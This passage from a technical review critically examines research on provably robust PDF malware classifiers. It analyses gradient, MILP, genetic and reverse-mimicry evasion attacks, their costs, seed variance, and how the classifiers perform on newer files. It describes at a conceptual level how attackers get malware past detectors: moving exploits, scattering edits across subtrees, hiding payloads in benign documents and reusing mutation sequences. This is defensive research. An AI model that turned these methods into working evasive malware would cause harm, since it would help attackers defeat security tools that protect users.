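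Later work on monotonic detectors attributes their loss of accuracy to the features they use. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that a monotonic classifier withstands any number of attacker changes if those changes can only raise feature values. It also proves a converse, that any detector robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a transformation of the features followed by a monotonic classifier. Monotonicity therefore need not reduce accuracy if the features are right, but the proof does not provide a practical way to find those features.

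*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that earlier monotonic detectors lost accuracy because they could not count benign features as evidence. Its Android malware detector, MalSets, first converts each feature's name into a list of numbers that a neural network can adjust freely. It then keeps only the largest value in each position across all the app's features and passes the result to a monotonic classifier. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but never lower them, so it never lowers the malware score. Herzog and colleagues report that none of five types of attack evaded MalSets and that it matched the best detectors on unaltered apps.

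MalSets might reduce the false alarms that come with property E, but nobody has shown this for PDFs. Its guarantee covers only additions, and Herzog and colleagues exclude removal from their tests. They note that attackers also evade PDF detectors by deleting content, which properties A and C address.

### The 85% and 67% rates for earlier retraining

The sources do not support the simple comparison that Chen and colleagues make between their 0.56% false positive rate and two earlier results. In their account, adversarial retraining had raised the rate to as much as 85% for a PDF classifier and to 67% for an Android classifier.

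The 85% comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Evans, 2017), the slides of a talk on work with Weilin Xu and Yanjun Qi. They retrained a version of Hidost in two rounds on evasive malware that their genetic search had produced. After the second round, the FPR was 85% on a set of benign files called "Genome" and 53% on Contagio's benign files. The Genome files were probably the documents from which the search took material to insert, since Chen and colleagues use the word in that sense. The 53% is the closer comparison because Chen and colleagues' 0.56% also comes from Contagio files.

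Much of the increase came from adding evasive malware without adding benign files to match. The malware contained pieces copied from benign documents, so the retrained classifier could learn to treat those pieces as signs of malware. In Evans's earlier slides, *Classifiers Under Attack* (2016), retraining without new benign files gave an FPR of 77%, and the attack evaded the classifier with 49% of the files. Including new benign files brought the FPR back to 0.0%, but the attack then succeeded every time.

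Evans described those experiments as still in progress. Three months later, *Classifiers Under Attack* (Evans, 2017) reported that retraining with all the benign files available to the attacker gave an FPR of 7% and an evasion rate of 11%. That FPR is still more than ten times Robust A+B's, but far below 85%.

The 67% is an evasion rate, not an FPR. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) altered Android malware by adding up to 20 features per app, then continued training their classifier on some of the altered apps. Before this retraining, 73% of the malware that the classifier had detected could evade it after alteration. With 100 altered apps added, the figure was 67%. They give no FPR for the retrained networks, but the original networks of the same size had FPRs between 1.29% and 3.96% at the settings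 used for retraining.

All five networks that Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained had false positive rates between 0.07% and 0.15%. Retraining on altered malware therefore doesn't have to cause many false alarms, at least when the alterations stay within a few subtrees or take only a few fixed forms. Robust A+B had 11 more false alarms than Adv Retrain A+B among 2,698 benign files, but it was proved robust to insertion for 91.86% of the malware, compared with none for Adv Retrain A+B.

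### One training run per network

Chen and colleagues report one set of scores for each network and do not say how much the scores would vary between training runs. A random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs can produce equally accurate networks with different verified robust accuracies (VRAs).

The share of inputs for which robustness can be proved can vary greatly between networks that differ only in their random seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise digits, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. When each pixel could change by up to 0.007, α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 54.3% of the test images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For ten networks trained to detect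 frost in pictures of Mars, that standard deviation was as high as 11.8 points.

These figures probably overstate the problem for the PDF networks' main scores. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to make a network provably robust, and they verified only 100 images per network. Their scores also varied most where the average was near the middle of the scale. A network trained directly for a property reached a VRA of 99.77%, and if its usual score is close to that, it has much less room to vary.

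A network's scores are more doubtful on properties it did not train for, and comparing Robust D with Robust E gives some idea of how much. Properties D and E require the same thing for almost any PDF, so the two networks trained for nearly the same goal, and their scores on D and E differ by less than a point. On property A, which neither network trained for, Robust D has a VRA of 18.00% and Robust E has 62.68%. Their ERAs under the attack within property A are nearly equal, at 66.28% and 67.10%, so the bounds may differ more than the networks' actual robustness does. The gap in VRA could be due to chance, or to Robust D having trained on 42 times as many intervals.

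The conflict between insertion and deletion is unlikely to be an accident of one run, since Robust B, Robust D, Robust E and the monotonic classifiers all score lower on A than the ordinary network. But the exact size of the drop to 46.43% may well depend on the seed, as may smaller differences, such as 15 versus 16 false alarms.

Training Robust A+B with ten seeds would take about 14 hours on the hardware used in 2020 and would show how much VRA and FPR vary. Choosing the best of the ten by its test-set results would give too favourable a result. When Le and Cao split their test images into two halves, the networks with the most proofs on one half also tended to have the most on the other for digits, but only weakly for the pictures of Mars.

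## Attacks that search without respecting the bound

A proof of robustness covers only the edits specified in the property, and real attackers can make others. Chen and colleagues expected the proofs to slow these attackers down. An attacker who cannot succeed by inserting or deleting within a single subtree has to find a combination of edits that works without breaking the exploit.

### What the proofs guarantee about a longer search

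The proofs alone make the shortest possible attack only slightly longer. Under Robust A+B, at least 91.5% of the test malware has proofs for both property A and property B. An evasive variant of such a file must differ from the original in at least two subtrees, or combine an insertion with a deletion in one, so two edits or a single replacement could be enough. If attackers need ten or forty edits in practice, it is because training also changed how the network behaves outside the proven ranges, which only experiments can show.

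Attackers were already combining edits before anyone trained classifiers this way. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) produced 2,859 working variants that evaded the original Hidost classifier. Of these, 761 only added features, 21 only removed them and 2,077 did both. Properties A and B could have ruled out at most 782 of the variants, and fewer if some of those edits were spread over several subtrees. But many of the mixed variants probably contained unnecessary edits, because the search was not designed to minimize them.

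The properties also constrain only the label, while most of these searches use the score. Suppose an insertion under /Root/Pages lowers the example file's margin from 5 to 1. The file is still labeled malicious, so the insertion does not violate property B. But an attacker who can see the score learns that it helped and can build on it. Robust training partly counteracts this, because the robust loss keeps falling as the worst-case margin rises above zero.

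Chen and colleagues tested their argument with attackers who may change anything in a malicious file:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | What the attacker may change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Everything, including the weights | Any feature, in either direction | A row of features |
| MILP attack | Everything, including the model's parameters | Any feature, in either direction | A row of features |
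| Enhanced genetic attack | The features and type of model, plus the label and score of each file submitted | Any object in the file | A working malicious PDF |
| Adaptive genetic attack | The same, plus how the defence works | Any object in the file, with edits chosen to suit the defence | A working malicious PDF |

They also tested reverse mimicry, which starts from a benign file and is the subject of the next section.

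### The gradient attack

The unrestricted gradient attack repeatedly changes whichever features the network's gradient suggests will make the row look more benign. Chen and colleagues let it run for up to 200,000 iterations and recorded the L0 distance, which is the number of features that differ between the original file and its variant:

| Network | ERA at the end | L0 distance at which every file had evaded |
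|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 19 |
| Robust A | 0% | 36 |
| Robust A+B+E | 0% | 68 |
| Robust D | 0.03% | Not reached |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 0.32% | Not reached |
| Robust A+B | 7.38% | Not reached |

According to the abstract, the robust model has 7% higher robust accuracy than every baseline against unrestricted attackers with full knowledge. That claim is based on the last row, where 252 of the 3,416 files never evaded Robust A+B.

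But those 252 files were not robust. In the earlier test of property E, a gradient attack that could only insert had already got every file past the same network. An unrestricted attacker can make the same insertions, so the network's true robustness against such an attacker is zero. The ERA of Robust A+B reached 7.38% after 60 iterations and stayed there for the remaining 199,940 because the greedy search had stalled.

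Chen and colleagues report that the attack converged but don't explain why. It may have kept reversing its own changes. The margin 0.4 − x + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), used earlier as an example of a safe file that is hard to verify, shows how this could happen. The slope is −1 at x = 0, so the attack inserts the path, and +1 at x = 1, so the attack deletes it. The margin is 0.4 at both points, and the attack can repeat these two steps forever. An attack that can only insert can't delete the path, so it has to move on to another feature. If each of the search's 200,000 iterations changed at least one of the 3,514 features, it must have returned to some of them many times.

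A later test of Robust A+B+E also shows how much an ERA depends on the search. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked the released model by flipping features. An attack with access to the gradient reduced the model's robust accuracy to zero, while a genetic search that used only the model's scores and up to 1,000 queries left it at 81%. Both attacks could flip the same features. Liu and colleagues describe both settings as idealized because they assume that the attacker can see the model's gradients or confidence scores.

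### The MILP attack on monotonic classifiers

Gradient attacks do not work on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, so Chen and colleagues attacked the monotonic classifiers with a mixed integer linear program (MILP). It represents every branch of every tree as a variable and finds the smallest number of feature changes that produces a benign label. All 3,416 files evaded all four monotonic classifiers within 15 changes. The smallest classifier, with ten trees, failed on a tenth of the files after two deletions and on all of them within six changes. Using more than 100 trees did not improve robustness further.

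Chen and colleagues compare this with Robust A+B, which still had an ERA of 10.54% at 15 changes under the gradient attack, and conclude that their network is more robust. But the MILP attack finds the minimum number of changes that works for each file, while the gradient attack finds a number that works but may be far above the minimum. A better search could lower the 10.54%, perhaps to zero. Running an exact solver on Robust A+B too would make the comparison fair.

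The same figure means that about nine in ten files evaded Robust A+B with 15 or fewer feature changes. Most malware therefore needs fairly few changes in feature space to evade the network.

### How many of the rows became working malware

An attack on features can remove the exploit without noticing, because the gradient carries no information about what the file does when someone opens it. To see how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues turned 495 of the altered rows back into PDFs for each classifier. They deleted the objects whose features had gone from 1 to 0 and inserted objects from benign files for those that had gone from 0 to 1, choosing objects with as few children as possible. They then ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to check for malicious behaviour. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

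| Classifier | Rebuilt PDFs labeled benign, of 495 | Labeled benign and still malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 354 | 6 |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 300 | 0 |
| Monotonic 100 | 495 | 0 |
| Robust C | 466 | 126 |
| Robust A+B | 1 | 0 |
| Robust A+B+E | 294 | 60 |

On average across the 13 neural networks, fewer than 30 of the 495 files both evaded the classifier and still worked. None did against the monotonic classifiers, because the MILP solver's solution always deleted the exploit.

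These counts are a poor way to rank the classifiers. Ten times as many working files got past Robust A+B+E as got past the ordinary network, although the ordinary network is much easier to evade with real files. The counts depend on which features the attack happened to change, whether the exploit needed them, and how the PDFs were rebuilt. For Robust A+B, more than 90% of the altered rows were classified as benign but only one rebuilt PDF was, so the rebuilt files must usually have had different features from the rows they came from. Inserting one object can bring in others, and a more careful conversion might have produced more evasive files.

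Chen and colleagues treat robustness to these unrealistic rows as equally important, arguing that earlier work had shown it to carry over to real attacks. The work they cite supports this only in part. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) found that defending against attacks on features worked against real attacks for content-based PDF detectors, but had limited effect for detectors that use structural features, as Hidost does. For both kinds, results improved significantly when the simulated attacker had to respect conserved features, which attackers can't change on their own without breaking the malware.

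### A genetic attack that keeps the malware working

EvadeML, which Xu and colleagues wrote in 2016, tests every variant it makes to check that the malware still works. It starts from a malicious PDF, called a seed, and makes random insertions, deletions and replacements, taking new material from benign documents. A sandbox opens each variant in an old version of Acrobat Reader and records whether it still makes the same network requests as the seed. EvadeML ranks the variants that do by the classifier's score and starts the next round from the best ones. Tong and colleagues consider EvadeML stronger than most attacks that produce real files, because those usually only insert content.

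Chen and colleagues strengthened EvadeML by making its insertions more likely to change features that the network uses. They also kept the variants in each round more diverse so that the search was less likely to get stuck. They ranked the variants by the log probability of benign minus the log probability of malicious, which is the margin with its sign reversed.

The attack used 495 seeds, all from the test set and all among the 500 that Xu and colleagues had selected. Those 500 are a narrow sample of malware. Of the 10,980 malicious files in the Contagio collection, only 1,414 showed network activity in the 2016 sandbox, and the 500 selected each exploited one of two Acrobat Reader flaws, reported in 2007 and 2009. The results may not apply to malware that works in other ways, such as files whose exploit depends on many more objects.

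Every seed eventually evaded the ordinary network, Adv Retrain A+B, Ensemble A+B and Robust A+B. Each of the four took between three days and two weeks on one desktop computer running 32 virtual machines:

| Classifier | Smallest L0 distance of any evasive variant | L0 distance at which every seed had evaded | Mutations needed for every seed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49 | 133 | 2 |
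| Adv Retrain A+B | 39 | 252 | 6 |
| Ensemble A+B | 134 | 300 | 7 |
| Robust A+B | 159 | 475 | 43 |

The paper's two best-known figures on attacker cost compare the first and last rows:

```
mutations:    43 / 2    = 21.5   (reported as 21 times)
L0 distance:  475 / 133 = 3.6
```

Both ratios use the hardest seed for each classifier, which makes them sensitive to a few unusual files. One mutation was enough against the ordinary network for all but two of the 495 seeds. If those two had also needed only one, the first ratio would have been 43. The median seed needed one mutation against the ordinary network and 11 against Robust A+B. Compared with Ensemble A+B, the strongest of the three rivals in this table, evading Robust A+B took about six times as many mutations and 1.6 times the L0 distance in the worst case.

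Even with these reservations, the experiment supports the argument about building blocks. The proofs for A and B rule out most single edits but guarantee almost nothing beyond that, yet the median attack took 11 mutations. The network evidently became harder to evade outside the ranges it had trained on. Chen and colleagues give a single set of attack results for each classifier, so part of the effect could come from chance in one training run or one random search.

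The enhanced attack was not effective against the monotonic classifier or Robust A+B+E, both of which resist insertion anywhere. Deletions made during the search lowered the malicious score, but they sometimes removed the exploit as well.

### Attacks designed for each defence

Chen and colleagues then adapted the genetic attack to each of the three strongest classifiers, using what they knew about that classifier's defence.

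The attack on Monotonic 100 could move the exploit to another place in the file from which it would still run. Moving an object also removes it from its old position, so the monotonic guarantee, which covers only additions, does not apply. One such move was enough to evade the classifier for about 70% of the seeds, and all of them evaded it within an L0 distance of 10. The smallest evasive change involved a single feature. The classifier's VRA of about 99% for insertion anywhere therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could also move objects.

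The researchers did not expect moving the exploit to work against Robust A+B, because they regard a move as covered by the insertion and deletion properties. Strictly speaking, it is not covered, because a move combines both kinds of edit and each property covers only one. The move may well fail against this network in practice, but the paper reports no separate result for it.

The scatter attack against Robust A+B spreads its insertions and deletions over different subtrees. It targets a gap in the properties, since A and B each cover edits in only one subtree. The median number of mutations fell from 11 to 8, while the median L0 distance rose from 228 to 289. The smallest L0 distance of any evasive variant rose from 159 to 263.

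The attack on Robust A+B+E combined moving with scattering. After three weeks, 44% of the seeds had still not evaded the network, and the others had needed up to 14 mutations. The search had stalled because its variants were too similar to one another, and Chen and colleagues say that it needs further improvement to evade the model fully. The 44% is an upper bound that a better search would probably lower. The gradient attack had already found a benign-looking row for every test file, and 60 of the rebuilt PDFs were working malware. Xu and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a classifier that withstands their search is not necessarily robust, since a skilled attacker can make changes that a random search would not find. Still, Robust A+B+E has the best result of any classifier against the genetic attacks, with an FPR of 1.89%.

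Chen and colleagues say in their slides that, under adaptive attacks, their robust model takes 3.7 times more mutations and 10 times the L0 distance to evade. These figures compare Robust A+B with the monotonic classifier, each facing the attack designed for it. The factor of 10 is hard to reconcile with the distances in the paper. The monotonic classifier had failed on every seed at a distance of 10 features, while evading Robust A+B on any file took changes to at least 263 features, or 26 times as many.

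### What evasion costs the attacker

L0 distance, mutation count and computing time give very different impressions of how much harder the attacker's work became.

An attacker can change many features with one mutation, so a large L0 distance doesn't necessarily mean a difficult attack. The argument for L0 distance is that each additional change might break the exploit or make the file look odd. But against the ordinary network, a single mutation was usually enough, and the smallest evasive change involved 49 features, so one insertion must have changed at least that many. An automated search can do this as easily as it changes one feature. Inserted pages also don't interfere with a script that runs when the file opens, and the victim may never notice them.

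A large L0 distance may also reflect the attack more than the classifier. The gradient attack got every file past the ordinary network within 19 feature changes, while the genetic attack always used at least 49. The gap is wider for Robust A+B, where most files evaded detection within 15 changes under the gradient attack, but the genetic attack always used at least 159. Some of this difference comes from the need to keep the malware working, since few of the small sets of feature changes produced usable files. But the genetic attack also inserts whole objects from benign documents without trying to limit the number of changed features, so its distances are not minimums.

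Mutation count better reflects the attacker's effort, because longer sequences of edits are harder to find by chance. Chen and colleagues took the material they inserted from four benign PDFs containing 42,629 objects in total. A file with ten places for an insertion would allow about 426,000 single insertions and 180 billion sequences of two. If an attacker had to guess the whole sequence at once, even a few extra mutations would make evasion infeasible.

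The genetic search builds its sequence of mutations step by step, keeping each variant that lowers the malicious score and mutating it further, so the work grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Many of the mutations are also unnecessary. Xu and colleagues wrote that trace length, their term for the number of mutations, "is not a good measure of evasion complexity". Their longest sequence against Hidost had 85 mutations but changed only 23 features, so at most 23 well-chosen mutations would have had the same effect.

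L0 distance and mutation count can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a classifier has become easier to evade. Against Robust A+B, the scatter attack reduced the median number of mutations by about a quarter but increased the median L0 distance by about a quarter.

The main resource an automated attacker uses is computing time, which increased much less than 21 times. Three days for 495 seeds is about 9 minutes per seed, and two weeks is about 41 minutes. Chen and colleagues don't say how long each classifier took, but even if the ordinary network took three days and Robust A+B took two weeks, the increase is less than fivefold. This may understate the gap somewhat, because the search tests 48 variants in every round even when the first one works. But an average of 41 minutes on a desktop computer would not deter many attackers.

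Search time is also easy to reduce. In the 2016 experiments, running variants in the sandbox took most of the time, and Xu and colleagues pointed out that the tests are independent, so more machines would speed up the search. They also reused successful sequences of mutations on new seeds. One sequence of 61 mutations worked on 334 of the 500 files, so an attacker with many files to disguise doesn't need a long search for each one.

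A better search method can reduce the work of an attack by more than robust training increased it. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) describes EvadeHC, an attack that uses only the classifier's malicious or benign label, without any score. It evaded PDFrate and Hidost with every file in the experiment, and took up to 80 times less work to run than the baseline search. Hiding the scores would therefore not protect a classifier from this kind of attack, although it would prevent EvadeML from ranking its variants. Chen and colleagues discuss EvadeHC but did not test their networks against it.

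The number of sandbox runs and classifier queries before the first working variant would be a more useful measure of an attacker's effort than L0 distance or mutation count. It does not depend on the speed of the attacker's computers. The number of queries also matters separately when the classifier runs on someone else's server, because the operator might notice thousands of similar files. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can query it unobserved. The 2020 experiments must have involved many sandbox runs and queries, but the paper reports neither count.

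## Hiding a malicious payload in a benign PDF

The attacks in the previous section modify a malicious PDF. An attacker can also start with a harmless PDF and insert an exploit. Chen and colleagues' five properties don't cover that edit, because each defines its variants by their distance from a malicious file.

### Mimicry and reverse mimicry

In a mimicry attack, the attacker adds content from benign documents to malware until the file resembles them. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) traces mimicry of PDFs to Smutz and Stavrou in 2012 and Šrndić and Laskov in 2013. Both pairs simulated the attack by changing feature values. Šrndić and Laskov's 2014 attack on PDFrate used real files, and Šrndić describes it as the first automated practical attack on a machine-learning PDF detector in use. According to Tong and colleagues, the attack software picked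 30 benign documents for each malicious file to imitate, built one variant per benign document, and kept the variant that looked most benign to the classifier.

*Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013) introduced the opposite attack, reverse mimicry. The attacker starts with a document that the classifier already labels benign and adds as little malicious material as possible, so that the few features that change don't alter the label. The payload can be a script, an executable file or another PDF. The attacker doesn't need to know how the classifier works.

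Property B covers mimicry when the attacker inserts all the added content into one subtree, and property E covers it wherever the content goes. An attacker who copies a whole benign document into a malicious file will usually add to many subtrees, so proving property B is not enough. Chen and colleagues say that reverse mimicry is outside all five properties.

### The 250-file test

Chen and colleagues tested reverse mimicry with payloads from the malware they had used in the genetic attacks. They used an analysis program to find the suspicious objects in each malicious file and inserted those objects into a benign PDF. When run in the sandbox, 250 of the resulting files were still malicious. Some of the others failed because the exploit depended on objects the program had missed.

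| Classifier | Detected, of 250 | ERA | FPR on ordinary benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0 | 0% | 0.07% |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 0 | 0% | 0.15% |
| Ensemble A+B | 0 | 0% | 0.26% |
| Robust A+B | 0 | 0% | 0.56% |
| Monotonic 100 | 122 | 48.8% | 1.78% |
| Robust A+B+E | 127 | 50.8% | 1.89% |

Robust A+B, the network that produced the paper's main results, did no better than the ordinary network. Only the two classifiers built to resist insertion anywhere in the file detected anything.

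In their introduction, Chen and colleagues present the last two rows as a 2% advantage over the strongest rival. The difference is five files, which is too few to rank the two classifiers. If the results were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +11 percentage points. A paired comparison would be more sensitive because both classifiers judged the same files, but Chen and colleagues do not report which files each one detected. In the best case for Robust A+B+E, it detected all 122 files that the monotonic classifier detected, plus five more. Even then, if two equally good classifiers disagreed on five files, all five would favor the same classifier about 6% of the time.

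The 250 files may also be weaker evidence than they appear. Chen and colleagues write that they injected different payloads into "a benign file" and do not say how many host documents they used. If they used only one, the files' features would differ only in the paths that the payloads added. Hidost features ignore what a script does, so many different exploits could produce the same features. A detection rate near 50% could therefore mean that the classifier recognised one or two common sets of added paths.

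An earlier test varied the hosts instead. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017) describes a public set of 1,500 reverse mimicry files, with 500 benign hosts for each of the three kinds of payload. All 500 files with an injected script contain the same script, partly to show whether the host's structure affects detection. Neither test combines many hosts with many payloads, which would separate the effect of the host from that of the payload.

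Liu and colleagues later found a similar result for Robust A+B+E. They made reverse mimicry files from 500 seeds and checked them in a sandbox. The released network detected just over half of these files.

These scores are upper bounds, like any ERA. In their 2018 survey, Maiorca and colleagues describe reverse mimicry as an attack in which the attacker changes the payload if the first one fails. An attacker who can also choose among many hosts has more chances to succeed than the 2020 test allowed.

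Along with the additional detections, Robust A+B+E raised 36 more false alarms than Robust A+B on the 2,698 benign test files. If one scanned file in 1,000 were a benign document with a hidden payload, switching to Robust A+B+E would cause about 26 additional false alarms for each additional detection.

### Why the guarantees mostly did not apply

Chen and colleagues attribute the monotonic classifier's detections to its constraint, which also applies to benign files. They take the Robust A+B+E result as evidence that robust training can generalize beyond the trained properties. Comparing sets of paths suggests a more specific explanation, based on an analysis of how the features and properties work, but no one has tested it.

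Let M be the set of listed paths in a known malicious file, and V the set in a benign host after the attacker has added the payload. Two sets describe the difference:

```
gained = V − M    (paths that V has and M lacks)
lost   = M − V    (paths that M has and V lacks)
```

Property E covers V if V has lost no paths. Property B also requires all gained paths to lie in one subtree. The deletion properties cover V only if it has gained no paths. If V has both gained and lost paths, none of the five properties covers it.

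Take the example file from the first section as the source of the payload. Suppose the host is an ordinary report with no script. It has the example file's six paths outside /Root/OpenAction, plus 200 others spread over several subtrees. The outcome depends on where the payload ends up:

| Payload in the host | Gained, compared with the example file | Lost | Properties that cover the result |
|---|---|---|---|
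| The complete /Root/OpenAction subtree | 200 | 0 | D and E |
| The same subtree without /Length | 200 | 1 | None |
| A script under /Root/Names | 200 and the script's new paths | 5 | None |
| A script on paths outside the feature list | 200 | 5 | None |

In the first row, property E applies even though the attacker started from a benign file. The features do not record the order of the edits, so adding the script to the report gives the same features as adding the report's contents to the malware. If property E has been proved for the example file, the classifier must label the combined file malicious.

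The proof can come from a malicious file other than the one that supplied the payload. In the second row, V might contain all the paths of another malicious file that lacks /Length, and a proof for that file would then cover the result. Malicious files with few paths are especially useful because many documents contain all of those paths. This could explain why Robust A+B+E detected about half of the files. The monotonic classifier has a similar guarantee for every file it labels malicious.

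Robust A+B satisfies property B, but that property would cover V only if all of the host's additional content were in one subtree. An ordinary document has fonts, metadata and other entries in several subtrees, and together these can outweigh the signs of a script, as the bounded attack on property E had already shown for this network.

Property E can cause false alarms on benign documents with legitimate scripts for the same reason. If a legitimate script and an exploit occupy the same paths in otherwise identical documents, the two documents have the same feature row, so no classifier that uses these features can separate them.

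The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure, in which the payload's paths are not on the list and the row is therefore identical to the unmodified host's. Tong and colleagues saw this when they tested reverse mimicry with 376 working files. Some evaded classifiers based on structural paths because the script was on paths the classifiers did not use as features. More robust training cannot correct this without also causing a false alarm on the host.

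One could test this explanation by counting how many of the 250 files contain every path in at least one malicious file that has a proof of property E. If the count is close to 127, the detections follow from the property. If it is much lower, the network has learned something more general, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

### Allowing insertion and deletion together

A property that allowed insertion and deletion at once would let every feature in each chosen subtree take any value from 0 to 1, whatever its value in the original file. With one subtree, this would cover replacements, which properties A and B leave out. It still would not cover most reverse mimicry, because the host usually differs from the source of the payload in many subtrees.

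If the property allowed both insertion and deletion in all 42 subtrees, an attacker could change all 3,514 features freely. The property would then cover every possible feature vector, and the classifier could satisfy it only by labelling every file malicious. A workable property therefore has to keep some features fixed.

The conserved features that Tong and colleagues identified are natural ones to hold fixed, since an attacker can't change one of them alone without breaking the malware. They found seven for a version of Hidost with about 1,000 features and eight for an earlier version with about 6,000. A combined property could hold these at their values in the malicious file and let everything else vary. The classifier would then have to label every file with the same conserved feature values as malicious.

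Tong and colleagues' results suggest how much this would reduce accuracy. They trained a classifier that used only the eight conserved features of the earlier version. At an FPR of 4%, it missed 11% of unaltered malware. Flagging every PDF that contained JavaScript gave the same FPR, because 4% of the benign files used it, and missed 14% of the malware. These error rates are far worse than those of Robust A+B+E on Contagio files. Reverse mimicry also still got a substantial share of files past the classifier that used only conserved features.

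Conserved features worked better as a limit on simulated attacks during training than as the classifier's only features. Against reverse mimicry, a Hidost classifier trained with this limit was nearly 20 percentage points more robust than one that used only the conserved features. This method does not prove robustness, but it lets the classifier use all its features.

### Properties that start from a benign file

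Chen and colleagues propose also training robustness properties for benign files, to defend against attackers who start from a benign PDF. Because property E raised the false positive rate, they plan to begin with insertions at a small subtree distance. The label that such a property requires after the insertion is important, but they do not say what it would be.

Property B cannot simply be extended to benign files. The classifier would then have to keep labeling a file benign even after an attacker inserted an exploit into it, so proving the property would prove that the attack succeeds.

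It would also contradict property B for malware. Consider a benign document with the example file's six ordinary paths and some font entries under /Root/Pages. Adding /Root/OpenAction to this document gives the same row as adding the font entries to the malicious example file. Property B requires the label malicious for that row and the other property requires benign, so no classifier can satisfy both.

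Chen and colleagues had already stated a property of this kind for Ensemble A+B, under which any PDF keeps its label after an insertion in one subtree. The ensemble detected none of the 250 files, but the property may not be the reason. Most of the copies the ensemble makes of such a file still contain the payload, so the ensemble could have detected the file if its network had recognised any of those copies.

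To stop reverse mimicry, a property would have to require a malicious label once the insertion contains an exploit. One could define a list of payload patterns, such as the five /Root/OpenAction paths in the example file, and require the classifier to label every benign training file malicious when a pattern is added. Each interval would fix the pattern's features at 1 and let the absent features in the same subtree range from 0 to 1 to allow for variations. With ten patterns, the 6,296 benign training files would produce at most 62,960 intervals, about as many as property C, for which training took 25 minutes.

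This would cover many combinations that property E misses, because the proofs would start from the hosts instead of the malware. But the proofs would apply only to those hosts and the listed patterns. An attacker can use a new document, which again has both gained and lost paths compared with any document in the training set. Benign files that already contain one of the patterns would have to be left out, and similar files would probably become false alarms.

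Another possible property would require the classifier to keep labeling benign files as benign after harmless insertions only, such as extra pages or metadata. This would help control false alarms but would not detect hidden payloads. It would also need a reliable definition of harmless. That definition could start by excluding scripts, automatic actions, forms and embedded files, but four of the 27 exploited Adobe Reader flaws listed in Maiorca and colleagues' survey involve embedded images or fonts. A malicious image can occupy the same path as an ordinary one, so requiring the classifier to accept inserted pages could also make it accept an exploit.

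Hidost features cannot distinguish a script that checks a form from one that attacks the PDF reader. A property that requires different labels for the two would need features that distinguish them.

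## Checking the classifier on newer files and against other defences

All the results so far come from one collection of PDFs. Chen and colleagues used the 2013 release of Contagio, so every file was at least seven years old when they presented the classifier. They do not mention splitting the files by date, so the test files probably come from the same years as the training files. A good score on this test shows that the classifier can handle more files of the same kind.

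A comparison in the same paper suggests that Contagio is fairly easy to classify. The monotonic classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on it, while the monotonic classifier that Incer and colleagues had built for executable files detected 62% of later malware in a collection of more than 1.1 million. Classifying executables is a different problem from classifying PDFs, so Contagio's easiness may not account for the whole gap.

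### A path list fixed in advance

The network has one input for each of the 3,514 paths in its training files. A document made with newer software may contain paths that no training file had, and Hidost leaves these out of the network's input. Omitting them can hide a script, as it did in Tong and colleagues' reverse mimicry test, or cause false alarms. If most of an ordinary document's structure is on unlisted paths, its input has few ones and may resemble the sparse malware in the training set.

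Counting how many of each new file's paths are on the list, and how many of its root keys are outside the original 42, would show how serious this problem is. Extending the list changes the number of inputs, so the network would have to be retrained and its properties proved again. Training should not take long. At the 2020 rate for property B, 15,000 new malicious files with 42 intervals each would take under four hours. Finding that many recent files with reliable labels is probably harder.

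### The 2025 test on later files

In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran Robust A+B+E on a newer set of files. They used the weights that Chen and colleagues had released, without retraining the model, and adapted only the surrounding code. They list 50 training epochs and batches of 64 for the model, whereas the 2020 paper gives 20 epochs and batches of 50. The discrepancy does not affect their results, and they may have copied the numbers from their own detector's settings.

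On Contagio the model had an accuracy of 99.15% and an FPR of 1.89%, the same as in 2020. This confirms that the published weights produce the published scores, but not that retraining would produce an equally good network, because both papers measured the same training run.

The newer set has about 21,000 malicious files from CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022, a Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity collection, and about 24,000 benign files from the internet. Liu and colleagues used timestamps to confirm that the files were collected after those in Contagio, and checksums to exclude duplicates. Checksums catch only exact copies, so the set may still contain variants of old malware that have the same paths as the originals.

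The table gives their results for Robust A+B+E and for two other defences, which a later part of this section describes. Everyone trained these classifiers on Contagio, and all figures are percentages:

| Classifier | Malware detected, Contagio | FPR, Contagio | Malware detected, later files | FPR, later files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust A+B+E | 99.97 | 1.89 | 97.04 | 25.28 |
| Conserved features | 99.75 | 4.96 | 97.31 | 12.59 |
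| Object graph, 20,000-file corpus | 99.97 | 0.11 | 97.82 | 8.60 |
| Object graph, 65,000-file corpus | 99.94 | 0.07 | 98.14 | 4.77 |

Robust A+B+E labelled about 6,100 of the later benign files, a quarter of them, as malicious. At this false positive rate, if one scanned file in 1,000 were malicious, only about one alarm in 260 would be real, compared with one in 20 at the rate measured on Contagio.

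The share of malware the classifier missed rose about a hundredfold, from 0.03% to 2.96% (about 620 files), though Liu and colleagues call the decrease in detection slight. They did not calculate any VRAs for the later files. A file that the classifier already misses fails every property, so the VRA on this set cannot be above 97.04% for any of them.

### Why the false alarms increased

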